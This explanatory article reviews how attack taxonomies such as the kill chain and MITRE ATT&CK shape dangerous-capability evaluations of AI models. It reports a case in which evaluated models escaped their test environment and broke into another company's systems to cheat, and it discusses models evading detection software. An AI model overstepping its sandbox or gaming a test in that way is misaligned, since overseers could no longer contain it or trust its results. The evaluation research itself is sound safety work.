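# Using attacker-behaviour taxonomies to structure dangerous capability evaluations of AI

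## Attack taxonomies and dangerous capability evaluations

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or making a biological weapon. AI developers and government institutes run these tests, often before a model's release. A real attack is long and varied, and nobody can safely rehearse all of it, so evaluators have borrowed attack taxonomies, which security analysts use to sort attackers' actions into stages or types. Evaluators now often use two taxonomies from computer security, Lockheed Martin's kill chain and MITRE's ATT&CK, to decide which cyber skills to test and how to interpret the scores. In biology, they use staged models of bioterrorism for the same purpose.

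In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. To apply that definition, an evaluator needs a threat model, which states who might attack whom, by what path and with what result. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (2024), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, separates tests of the most a model can do before its developer adds safeguards from tests of the safeguards themselves. The Forum similarly holds that even tests of the most a model can do should assume a particular attacker, such as someone who has stolen a model but lacks the computing power to retrain it, rather than one with unlimited resources.

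### The forms of evaluation

The easiest evaluation to run is the knowledge test, a set of questions with known answers. SecBench, one of several that *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes, has multiple-choice and short-answer questions on security, in Chinese and English. Some test recall and others test reasoning. Developers can rerun such a test on every new version of a model to catch changes early. But it cannot show whether a model that knows how an attack works could carry one out. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) says more cautiously that question-answering tests "may not reflect higher-order attacker competency on their own".

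In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden string, the flag. Grading is simple because the model either returns the flag or doesn't, but a correct flag does not prove that the model found it in the intended way. According to Musheno, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat.

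Scores on CTFs have risen quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its CTFs by difficulty, and before April 2025 no model could complete any at expert level. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at expert-level CTFs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But AISI points out that even an expert-level CTF tests a skill in isolation, whereas a real intrusion links dozens of steps across many machines.

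A cyber range is a simulated network meant to test whether a model can link many attack steps together, with each step depending on earlier ones. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that the institute began to build its own ranges because public CTFs were too simple and unrealistic and represented defensive monitoring poorly. One AISI range, called "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. In the April 2026 tests, Claude Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, but Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in later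 testing it became the first model to complete both.

These ranges are still easier than many real targets. AISI notes that they had no active defenders and that a model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. Success therefore supports only the conclusion that a model can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access.

Knowledge tests, CTFs and ranges usually examine a model working alone, while a human uplift study examines how people perform with one. Researchers split participants into a group that has the AI model and a control group that has, for instance, only web search, then compare how well each group does on the same task. Uplift is the improvement in an attacker's results from having AI, compared with the same attacker without it. The word implies that AI helps, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI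 Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label. A study can also find that AI made no difference or hindered participants.

Uplift studies come closest to measuring how much a model would help someone misuse it, but they are hard to run well. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, lists several of the problems. Samples are often small. People in the control group may get AI help unintentionally, because search engines now include AI, and they can also consult a commercial chatbot at home. This tends to shrink the measured difference between the groups. A finding of "no effect" from a small study whose control group may have used AI is therefore weak evidence that the model gives no help.

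### The kill chain

The phrase "kill chain" comes from US military targeting doctrine, which has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The doctrine calls the process a chain because a failure at any step interrupts it. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), analysts at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, applied this idea to computer intrusions in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns*. They described an intrusion as a chain that the intruder has to complete and the defender wants to break. The US Army already had a seven-step account of how terrorists plan an operation, and the US National Research Council had modelled attacks with improvised bombs as a chain running from funding to detonation.

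Their concern was the "advanced persistent threat", a well-funded group that spends years trying to get at an organisation's secrets. An intrusion by such a group passes through seven stages:

1. **Reconnaissance.** The attacker researches and selects targets.
2. **Weaponization.** The attacker packs malicious code into something deliverable, such as a document.
3. **Delivery.** The package reaches the target, for example as an email attachment.
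4. **Exploitation.** The code runs, through a software flaw or because a user has been fooled.
5. **Installation.** The attacker secures a lasting foothold on the machine.
6. **Command and control.** The compromised machine contacts the attacker's server, and the attacker can now direct it.
7. **Actions on objectives.** The attacker steals, alters or destroys data, or moves on to other machines.

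Hutchins and colleagues argue that "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary", because the attacker must get through every stage. They turned this argument into a planning grid, with the seven stages down one side and six defensive actions (detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive, destroy) along the other. An empty cell marks a gap that a security team might spend money on closing.

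Their evidence is a case from March 2009, when Lockheed Martin's incident team caught malicious emails on two successive days and linked them to one attacker. A third email arrived almost three weeks later and exploited a flaw that neither the software's maker nor the defenders knew about. Patching known flaws would not have stopped it, but the attacker had reused an internet address and a backdoor from the earlier attempts, so the defenders were able to stop the email at delivery.

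The claim that breaking one link stops an attack is true almost by definition for a single attempt, if every stage is necessary. But attackers can replace the part that failed and try again, so Hutchins and colleagues say that defenders keep their advantage only if they adapt faster than the attacker. They also assume that intruders have to reuse tools and infrastructure to keep intrusions economical. The 2009 case fits that assumption, but it covers only one attacker and three emails, and the account comes from the team that stopped the intrusions. The assumption also looks less safe if an AI model can produce new tools with little effort, because attackers would then have less need to reuse the tools that defenders recognise.

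The stages also differ greatly in size. Stage seven covers everything an intruder does after gaining control of the first machine, including spreading through a network, a task that takes up much of a range like "The Last Ones".

### ATT&CK

ATT&CK, a catalogue maintained by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, has much finer divisions. It is a public record of what cyberattackers have been observed to do, arranged by tactic and technique. *MITRE ATT&CK*, a design paper by Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018, revised 2020), traces the catalogue to an internal research project in which one team imitated known attackers on a monitored part of MITRE's network while another tried to detect them. The teams needed a common vocabulary, so they made the first version in 2013 for Windows networks. MITRE published it in 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics.

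A tactic is the attacker's goal at some point in an attack, and a technique is a way of reaching that goal. For example, stealing account names and passwords is a tactic, and extracting stored passwords from an operating system is one technique for doing it. Many techniques have sub-techniques. Procedures, the level below, are records of how a particular group or piece of software carried out a technique or sub-technique. A technique can serve several tactics, so the catalogue is not a strict hierarchy.

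ATT&CK has separate matrices for mobile devices and industrial control systems, but evaluators mostly use the one for enterprise networks. Version 18 had 14 enterprise tactics. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April record that version 19 split one of them, Defense Evasion, into Stealth and Defense Impairment, which made 15. The current edition, version 20 of October 13, 2026, has 15 enterprise tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October. An evaluation with results for "all 14 tactics" therefore used an older edition, and its totals will not match newer ones. MITRE lists the tactics as follows.

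| Enterprise tactic | What the attacker is trying to do |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning |
| Resource Development | Set up resources to support the attack |
| Initial Access | Get into the network |
| Execution | Run malicious code |
| Persistence | Keep the foothold |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher-level permissions |
| Stealth | Hide, and pass for normal activity |
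| Defense Impairment | Break security tools so that defenders cannot see or trust what is happening |
| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords |
| Discovery | Learn how the environment is laid out |
| Lateral Movement | Move to other parts of the environment |
| Collection | Gather the data that matters to the goal |
| Command and Control | Communicate with compromised systems |
| Exfiltration | Take the data out |
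| Impact | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data |

The table runs from preparation to damage, like a longer kill chain, but attackers don't have to follow its order. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, MITRE contrasts the kill chain's ordered phases with its own tactics, which "are unordered and may not all occur in a single intrusion". For example, an attacker may steal passwords, look around, move to another machine and steal more passwords there. Someone who only wants to wipe disks doesn't need to take any data out.

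The catalogue's strength is that its entries are based on evidence. Strom and colleagues draw mostly on public incident reports, and add published research by security testers where attackers seem likely to adopt it. This excludes techniques that are possible in theory but that attackers don't bother to use. But it also makes ATT&CK depend on what victims and security companies choose to publish, and Strom and colleagues state that the "vast majority" of discovered incidents never become public. They also had fewer reports of attacks on Linux and Mac systems than on Windows.

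They also write that ATT&CK is not an exhaustive list of ways to attack software and that defenders should not treat it as a checklist. They call it unrealistic to cover every technique, or every procedure within one technique, since attackers keep inventing variations.

A less obvious limit comes from how MITRE decides what counts as one technique. Its curators consider, among other things, whether a behaviour needs its own method of detection or its own countermeasure. They therefore placed a well-known family of attacks on website databases under a broader technique, the exploitation of any internet-facing program. Looking up a computer's network settings, which office technicians do every day with a built-in command, also counts as one technique. This division makes sense for someone deciding what to monitor, but it doesn't show how hard each technique is, which is what an evaluator of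 AI models most wants to know.

### Staged models of biological attack

Biosecurity analysts also divide attacks into stages. They differ on the names and number of stages, but in general an attacker has to plan, acquire what the plan requires, produce the weapon and release it. Biological attacks have been rare, so analysts rely on expert judgement, whereas ATT&CK can draw on incident reports. Biological attacks also involve physical work that a language model cannot do by itself. Musheno names materials, laboratory work and distribution as barriers that remain even when an attacker has good information. Any of them may be a bottleneck, a stage hard or costly enough to limit how many attacks succeed. Musheno cites two results that show why evaluators assess the stages separately. In one study, non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology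 task, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, AI had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage task. A high score for written planning may therefore be weak evidence that a model can help with production. However, the trial's models are well over a year old, so its result should not be assumed to hold for current ones.

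### ATT&CK and ATLAS

MITRE keeps a second catalogue, ATLAS, which is laid out much like ATT&CK but covers attacks on AI systems. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes it as a knowledge base of tactics, techniques and mitigations "targeting AI-enabled systems". For example, ATLAS would cover an outsider slipping hidden instructions to a company's chatbot. If the outsider instead used a chatbot to help break into the company's network, the attack would belong in ATT&CK, because the network is the target and the AI is a tool.

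*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) calls these two concerns "effect on model" and "effect on world". It describes ATLAS as a solid start on the first and recommends a new catalogue for the second, but warns that the new catalogue's owners should consider limiting public access in case it helps attackers. Dangerous capability evaluations deal with effects on the world, so ATT&CK is the catalogue they need. The boundary has become a little less clear since 2023. ATLAS now covers AI agents, which an attacker could hijack and use against other systems, and version 20 of ATT&CK includes techniques that involve AI.

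### Made for defenders

Hutchins and colleagues wanted to help security teams decide where to stop an intruder, and MITRE wanted to improve detection. Both had human attackers in mind. Hutchins and colleagues write that intruders have "hands on the keyboard" at the sixth stage of the kill chain, and that the malware of advanced groups needs a person to operate it.

Evaluators also treat the stages or techniques in these schemes as a population of skills, draw tests from it and score a model on each, as researchers at Google DeepMind have done with the kill chain. MITRE's own teams made similar use of ATT&CK from the beginning, to write attack scenarios, but their exercises took the attackers' skill for granted and graded the defence. Strom and colleagues give the main measure of success in those exercises as "How well are we doing at detecting documented adversary behavior?" AI evaluators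 instead grade the attacker, often with no defence present, using categories that MITRE drew up to help defenders know what to look for.

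## Turning an attack chain into a set of tests

The fullest published account of how to turn a list of attack stages into a set of tests is Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025). Rodriguez and colleagues argue that security teams couldn't use existing evaluation scores to decide what to do. For example, if a model does well on a CTF about reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), a company can't tell from the score whether to buy software that makes reverse engineering harder or rewrite its plan for responding to break-ins. They add that existing tests tended to skip whole phases of an attack.

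*Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) proposes a method with four steps. Evaluators choose a set of attacks that represents what real attackers do, find the stages that cost those attackers most, build tests for those stages, and express a model's results as a change in the attacker's costs. The stages come from the kill chain, and many of the technique names come from ATT&CK. The paper presents the attention to cost as new, because the older frameworks did not consider attackers who use AI.

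### Why cost

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main cyber danger from advanced AI is that it could make expensive stages of an attack much cheaper. Their example is finding a zero-day, a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. This can take an expert months, which few groups can afford. If AI did part of the work, more groups could afford the attack, and those that already could would attack more often if they chose to.

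Statisticians measure inflation by pricing a basket of goods that a typical household buys, weighting each item by its share of spending, and tracking the total. Rodriguez and colleagues propose a similar "basket of cyber goods" made up of typical attacks. Evaluators would then measure how much cheaper a new AI model makes the basket.

If a stage accounts for a share *s* of an attack's cost, and AI cuts the cost of that stage by a fraction *r*, the cost of the whole attack falls by a fraction *s* × *r*. The savings from different stages add up. Suppose an attack costs $100,000, with $60,000 spent on finding a flaw and $4,000 on picking a target. A model that halves the cost of finding the flaw saves the attacker $30,000, while one that picks the target for free saves $4,000. An evaluator who can test only one of these skills should test finding flaws, which is why it makes sense to look for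 bottlenecks before writing any tests.

It is less certain that cheaper attacks would lead to more attacks, because that depends on whether cost was holding attackers back. A criminal gang whose ransoms already bring in many times its expenses may attack less than it could because its members fear arrest or can't find accomplices they trust. Cheaper tools wouldn't change much for that gang. Rodriguez and colleagues allow for this uncertainty, writing that their method would show when a model affects the costs of attacks "and potentially incidence".

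### Choosing the attacks

For the first step, Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries. The records came from Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers. The researchers added incident data from Mandiant (Google's breach-investigation business) and a public database of significant cyber events kept by CSIS.

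Each of the twelve thousand records is an attempt to use AI rather than an attack, so the set is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The published examples include looking up known software flaws, adding an encryption function to existing code, and making fraudulent business emails more persuasive. TechTarget reported that the research covered 2024 and that the attackers had not managed to find new techniques with AI's help. Rodriguez and colleagues describe the records as an analysis of how known advanced persistent threat groups used Gemini, Google's own model, so the data would not include attackers whom Google hadn't identified or who ran a downloadable model on a private machine.

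They picked seven types of attack from these sources, favouring those that are common, that do serious damage, and that AI seemed likely to help with.

| Attack type | What the attacker does | One of the incidents cited |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Tricks people with fraudulent messages | Democratic National Committee email leak (2016) |
| Malware | Spreads malicious software | WannaCry (2017) |
| Denial of service | Overwhelms a service until it stops working | Dyn (2016) |
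| Man-in-the-middle | Secretly intercepts traffic between two parties | Superfish (2015) |
| SQL injection | Slips commands to a website's database | TalkTalk data breach (2015) |
| Zero-day attack | Exploits a flaw unknown to the software's maker | Stuxnet (2010) |
| Cross-site scripting | Plants malicious code in a web page that others view | Roundcube webmail (2024) |

The third criterion fits the inflation analogy poorly. A statistician who filled the basket with goods that seemed likely to rise in price would overstate inflation. Likewise, a basket of attacks that AI seemed likely to help with will tend to overstate how much AI lowers the cost of attacks in general. That is tolerable in an early-warning system, whose users mostly want to know where trouble might start, but it matters more if someone reads the result as an average.

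A more basic objection is that the seven types aren't attack chains. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) started from DeepMind's list when building their own models of cyber risk in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, but found that they couldn't use it unchanged. They write that its categories leave out the full sequence of events, since phishing "is just one step of an attack".

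They are right about phishing, but the problem extends to the rest of the list, which mixes ways of getting in (phishing), kinds of flaw (zero-days), tools (malware) and results (denial of service). One incident can therefore belong under several headings. Stuxnet, for example, is listed as a zero-day attack but was also malware. ATT&CK's curators placed SQL injection, a family of database attacks, inside a single broader technique, so DeepMind's representative chain amounts to less than one ATT&CK technique.

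Rodriguez and colleagues present their results by setting their attack types against all seven stages of the kill chain, so they could reply that each type is shorthand for a whole attack in which it plays the leading part. But the bottlenecks they name for phishing are researching the target, preparing the malicious content and getting it to the victim, which all happen before the attacker has gained access to anything. The Democratic National Committee leak, which they cite as an example of phishing, ended with the publication of stolen emails, and none of those bottlenecks covers finding, taking or publishing them.

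Murray and colleagues rebuilt the list with help from cybersecurity experts. Each of their nine scenarios names an attacker, a target and a path between them. In one, a capable criminal group breaks into a small company through a flaw in an internet-facing program, then encrypts the company's data and threatens to publish it. In a companion scenario, the same group does this to a large company. Comparing the two can show whether AI lets attackers reach better-defended victims. The category "malware" specifies no attacker or victim, so it can't support that comparison. Nine specific scenarios leave out a lot, however. Murray and colleagues also dropped scenarios in which they expected AI to make a negligible difference, so their selection is biased in the same direction as DeepMind's.

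### Finding the bottlenecks

To find bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues consider how much time, effort and knowledge a stage of an attack takes, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. They concede that quantifying these factors is subjective and depends on context.

They worked through Mandiant's records, which reconstruct real intrusions and their timelines. They also ran a study in which ten Google security specialists estimated the relative cost of each stage in 13 past attacks. A stage that made up at least 10% of an attack's cost counted as a bottleneck.

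The 10% threshold is low. The kill chain has seven stages, and if an attack's cost were spread evenly over them, each would take about 14% and all seven would count as bottlenecks. The rule excludes low-cost stages but does little to rank the high-cost ones, and an evaluator with a limited budget would want that ranking. Employees of one company made the estimates, which are informed guesses about what other people spent. Famous past attacks are also mostly successful ones, so a stage that regularly stops attackers may look low-cost in the records of the few who got through it.

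For each attack type, Rodriguez and colleagues also describe the bottlenecks. Malware developers have to write the program, get it onto the target, keep it there, hide it from security software and communicate with it covertly. For zero-day attacks, the bottlenecks include finding the flaw, turning it into something that works reliably, and keeping it secret until the attack. The paper pairs each list with ways AI might help, but these are expectations, not test findings. Some bottlenecks, such as keeping a flaw secret, would be hard to turn into a test of an AI model.

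### Building the tests

The third step calls for ambitious tests that imitate real networks, with security controls, simulated users, incomplete information and defenders who respond. Because the aim is to estimate the resources an attack requires, evaluators should record more than whether the model succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest comparing the model's speed with that of a person or an ordinary tool, judging how much expertise its user would still need, and checking whether it can repeat the task across many targets.

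The tests they ran were more conventional. They took 50 CTFs from the private library of Pattern Labs, a testing company now called Irregular. In some, the model had to find and exploit a flaw in a single service or machine. In others, it had to work without setting off detection software, or reach a broader goal in a simulated network. Private challenges were a sensible choice because a model may have seen the solutions to public ones in training. The drawback of any such challenge is that someone has put the answer there to be found. Irregular has since made this point in *FrontierCyber*, writing that tests with known solutions "inherit the limits of planted or documented exploit paths".

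The CTF format also restricts which bottlenecks a test can reach, because it is easy to hide a string of characters on a server and much harder to set up a test in which the model has to deceive a person to get it. Rodriguez and colleagues publish a table of 32 representative techniques that their challenges cover, sorted by kill-chain stage. Exploitation has eight entries and installation has three. None of the 32 is phishing or any other way of deceiving a person, although phishing comes first in their list of attack types.

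Some techniques also fit poorly into the kill-chain stages. The table puts exploiting flaws to gain higher permissions under delivery, but in Lockheed Martin's scheme none of the attacker's code has run at that stage, so there are no permissions to raise yet. Another evaluator might reasonably place the same challenge two stages later, which would change the scores for both stages even if the model stayed the same.

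### What the first model scored

Rodriguez and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental. For each challenge, the model received a goal, a description of the environment and instructions for its tools. It then had 30 turns, with one command per turn. That is too few for the 32 steps of AISI's "The Last Ones", even at one command per step.

The model solved 11 of the 50 challenges. It solved both of the "strawman" tasks, which only check that a model can follow basic instructions, and 4 of the 8 easy ones, which a person with limited experience could solve. It solved 4 of the 28 medium challenges, which take several steps, and 1 of the 12 hard ones, which can be difficult for an experienced practitioner.

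Rodriguez and colleagues also reported the results by skill, but only as percentages. If each challenge belongs to exactly one skill group, only one set of whole numbers matches these percentages and adds up to 11 solved out of 50.

| Skill | Solve rate | Count that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding detection and identification) | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 |
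| Information gathering and reconnaissance | 11.11% | 1 of 9 |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |

These figures are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. One more success in exploitation would have doubled that score to 12.5%. The model solved one challenge each in information gathering and exploitation, yet its score for information gathering is nearly twice as high. Even if the 15 operational-security challenges were a random sample of such tasks, which they are not, a standard 95% interval around 6 of 15 would run from about 16% to 68%. A group's score also depends on how hard its challenges are, so a low score may reflect difficult challenges as much as a weak skill.

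"Solved" needs some care as well. In an earlier version of the paper, Rodriguez and colleagues listed nine challenges that the model had completed, apparently leaving out the two strawman tasks, and gave the reliability of each. The rates ran from 5% to 66%. A challenge therefore counted as solved if the model managed it at least once over repeated attempts. (The text of that version put the total at 12 with no hard challenge solved, although its own list included a hard one. The final figures agree with the list.)

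In six of the nine, the model had to search or encrypt a large file system without triggering detection. These six challenges differ mainly in the type of detection and in whether the model could see how it worked. They are very probably the six successes counted in the 40% for operational security. The model succeeded about half the time when it could see how a simple detector worked, but 10% of the time or less in the four harder variants.

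This matters because Rodriguez and colleagues base much of their argument on the operational security results. They conclude that evaluators have concentrated on exploiting flaws and neglected evasion and persistence, where AI shows significant potential. Anyone can check the claim about neglect by looking at what other evaluators test, regardless of Gemini's score. But the claim about potential is based on about six similar challenges, most of which the model usually failed. The model could retry a CTF challenge after failing, but an intruder whom defenders catch nine times out of ten doesn't get ten tries at the same network.

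Rodriguez and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the pattern. The model often made small mistakes, such as using a command option that doesn't exist, and these did more harm in long sequences of commands. Evasion tasks needed fewer commands in a row to be exactly right. The model also fell back on generic strategies or got stuck trying slight variations of the same idea. The researchers judged that the model lacked the skills to give attackers "breakthrough capabilities".

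That judgement is now out of date. By November 2025 a later Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, had solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of the company's benchmark, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The design of the first test is still useful.

### From solve rates to costs

The fourth step was to calculate a "cost differential score", which would measure how far a model could lower the cost of the attacks in the basket. Rodriguez and colleagues propose the score but never publish one. They report solve rates and a heat map, a grid with attack types down the side and kill-chain stages across the top, shaded to show where AI might reduce costs. The cells contain no figures, and the grid has six rows instead of seven because cross-site scripting is missing.

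It would be hard to estimate how much money a model saves an attacker from its solve rate alone. Consider two stages at which a model succeeds once in ten attempts. In the first, a failed attempt costs a few cents and has no other consequence, so the attacker can run the model until it works, after ten attempts on average, and save nearly the whole cost of the stage. In the second, a failed attempt alerts the defenders, so the model may save the attacker nothing or even make the attack more expensive. To convert a solve rate into savings, an evaluator needs to know what failure costs, how much human checking the model's work requires, and what the attacker would have paid without the model. The extra measurements proposed in the third step would have supplied some of this information, but the published results don't include them.

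The gap also affects Rodriguez and colleagues' conclusion that current AI mainly increases attackers' speed and scale. Their results don't include how long the model took or how many targets it could handle. The conclusion may well have been right in early 2025, but the evidence for it has to come mostly from the records of misuse, in which attackers used AI to look things up and draft text, rather than from the 50 challenges.

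Google has since moved closer to a real cost estimate. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind describes a study of more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the previous 15 years. One or two experts per case estimated the cost of each stage, and the company then estimated the proportion of each stage that AI could foreseeably automate. These two estimates correspond roughly to *s* and *r* in the arithmetic above. With only one or two experts per case, though, it is hard to tell how much another expert would have disagreed.

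Even without prices, the heat map may help a defender decide where to look first. Rodriguez and colleagues connect the relatively high evasion score to the installation and command-and-control stages, and suggest that security teams check their defences there. They also propose using the method in reverse, to measure a defence by how much it raises the cost of an AI-assisted attack. That would be a good use of a cost score, but the method does not have one yet.

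### What past attacks leave out

Because the bottlenecks come from attacks that people carried out, they reflect what took people the most effort. This can hide stages that AI could make newly important, and the age of the data is only part of the reason. A study of how much effort attackers put in can't show what else they would have done if it had been easier.

A stage of an attack can look cheap because attackers have given up on doing it properly. For example, a gang that steals a million documents will not pay anyone to read them all. It may only search for a few keywords, so the reading stage looks cheap in the records, falls below the 10% line and is left out of the tests. But an AI model that could read everything would let the gang find the most damaging material about every victim. Google's records of misuse already include attempts to use AI to pick out sensitive documents in large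 collections.

Bottlenecks also shift when AI removes one of them. In the imaginary $100,000 attack, choosing a target takes 4% of the cost, too little to count as a bottleneck. If AI removes the $60,000 spent on finding a flaw, the same $4,000 becomes 10% of the remaining cost, and choosing a target becomes a bottleneck. Attackers may also switch to methods that have become cheap. A fixed set of tests will miss that switch, just as a price index with a fixed basket misses shoppers buying chicken when beef gets expensive.

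Rodriguez and colleagues also use records of misuse, which show what attackers want from AI regardless of what a stage used to cost. But those records date from 2024. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) reported that within the previous year attackers had shifted from using AI for productivity to deploying AI-enabled malware in live operations, including tools that change their behaviour while running. A set of tests based on what attackers asked Gemini in 2024 would give such malware little weight.

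The paper allows for something like this by describing the basket as "evolving" and committing to update the attack chains, bottleneck analysis and tests as models and misuse change. Updating is the right response, but it makes scores harder to compare over time. If a new model does worse on a new basket than an old model did on the old one, the new model may be weaker or the new basket may be harder. To tell which, evaluators have to run at least one old model on the new tests. They could also reserve a few tests for stages below the 10% line. If models suddenly did well on those, evaluators would have a reason to revisit the cost study before real attacks showed that it was out of date.

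## Measuring how much of ATT&CK the tests cover

Google DeepMind chose its tests by identifying which parts of past attacks took the most resources to carry out. Other evaluators start from ATT&CK and measure how much of it their tests cover. They label each test with the tactic or technique it exercises, count the labels and report a coverage figure.

### What the figure counts

Some evaluators design tests around specific ATT&CK techniques. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) presents 15 new challenges designed this way. One is based on a technique for moving between machines and requires the model to retrieve a flag from a remote service. Other evaluators label existing tasks by working out which techniques a solution involves. Those labels are easier to dispute because the task's writer may not have had ATT&CK in mind.

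The percentage depends on what the evaluator divides by. *What Lies Beneath the Surface* (Kouremetis, Dotter and Byrne, 2024) reports that a MITRE multiple-choice test for AI models covers all 14 tactics and 46 "TTPs" (tactics, techniques and procedures). Its coverage by tactic is 100%. If the 46 are all separate techniques, its coverage by technique is 24% of the 191 in version 11 of ATT&CK, but only 20% of the 227 in the current edition. Coverage by technique is lower if some of the 46 are sub-techniques. It also falls whenever MITRE adds techniques to ATT&CK, even if the test stays the same.

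Sometimes the denominator makes a coverage figure meaningless. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) lists 3CB's coverage as "100% (15/15)". ATT&CK had 14 enterprise tactics and far more than 15 techniques when 3CB came out, so the 15 are presumably 3CB's own challenges, in which case the figure would be 100% for any benchmark.

### OCCULT

The multiple-choice test is part of OCCULT, MITRE's framework for testing whether language models can help with cyberattacks or carry them out. Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues (2025) wanted an alternative to all-or-nothing tests such as CTFs, with results that relate to attacks a defender would recognise. In 2024 slides, MITRE had described existing results as, at worst, "nearly incomprehensible for a cyber defender".

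OCCULT classifies each test by capability area, use case and reasoning power. The capability area is the part of an attack that the test concerns. Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats* reports that these areas align with ATT&CK tactics, although the 2024 slides used broader headings such as "targeting". The use case is whether the model advises a human attacker, works alongside other attack software, or operates alone. Reasoning power includes planning, observing the environment and adapting when something fails.

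ATT&CK has no equivalent of the last two dimensions. A quiz question about stealing passwords and a live exercise in stealing them would have the same ATT&CK label but very different classifications in OCCULT. MITRE's team built three prototypes to try out OCCULT.

In TACTL (Threat Actor Competency Test for LLMs), a model answers multiple-choice questions that follow an attack scenario. A specialist in simulated attacks wrote the questions, and the software changes details such as user names and network addresses each time so that a model can't rely on memorised answers. DeepSeek-R1 was the first model to get more than 90% right. Cyber Security News reports that it scored 91.8% on a version with 183 questions, compared with 85.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On a shorter version, DeepSeek-R1 answered all 30 questions correctly.

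Those 30 questions cover 44 techniques, so some must be labelled with more than one technique. If a model gets such a question wrong, the evaluator can't tell which technique it failed to understand, though a right answer counts as evidence about all of them.

The network-analysis task is based on BloodHound, an open-source program that maps the routes an attacker could take through Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users and their permissions. MITRE's team generates the directory of an imaginary organisation, runs 12 standard queries in BloodHound, and asks the model to answer the same queries by reading the data. The score is the overlap between the two sets of answers. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B identified 52.5% of the high-value targets, according to Cyber Security News.

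BloodHound scores 100% by definition, and attackers can already download it, so a model that scores half that gives them little uplift on this task. The task is more useful as a test of whether a model can find what matters in a long, dense record, because attackers will often face records for which no ready-made tool exists. Each query is about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long.

CyberLayer is software that imitates a computer network and logs every event. The model chooses from more than 60 actions based on real tools. In one scenario, it has to get from one machine to another. MITRE's team ran each model 15 times and counted its actions. Cyber Security News reports that Llama 3.1 70B reached the goal in 8 steps and left 32 traces, while Cohere's Command R+ took 34 steps and left 200. All the models set off three to five times as many alerts as human operators would.

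A coverage count would record this scenario as one test of Lateral Movement. The number of traces also gives some indication of stealth and can distinguish between two models that both succeeded.

Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues point out in *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security* that the simulation leaves out the low-level workings of an operating system and restricts the model to predefined actions. The model therefore can't try anything the designers didn't foresee. In the 2024 slides, MITRE's team rated the quiz and the network-analysis task low on reasoning power and the simulation medium. None of the prototypes was rated high, the level at which a model would run an attack largely by itself.

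### Knowing about a tactic and carrying it out

A correct answer in TACTL shows that a model can recognise a sensible move after someone has described the situation and listed the options. During an intrusion, the model has to work out the situation, think of the options, write commands that run, interpret the output and recover from mistakes.

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports Amazon's own tests of Nova Premier and the earlier Nova Pro on public sets of security questions and on 40 public CTFs. Nova Premier did better than Nova Pro on the questions but not on the CTFs, which suggests that the two abilities can improve separately. However, each model had to solve each item in a single response, which suits questions much better than CTFs and may explain some of the gap.

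OCCULT's headline results don't show how far a model's knowledge carries over into action, because they are for DeepSeek-R1 on the quiz and for the Llama and Mixtral families in the simulation. Measuring that would require results from the same model on both.

Knowledge matters more in some of OCCULT's use cases than in others. When a human carries out the attack and only asks the model for advice, much of the model's contribution is knowledge, which a quiz can measure reasonably well. Even then, the attacker has to ask the right question and act on the answer. Scores above 90% also leave little room to distinguish stronger models from one another.

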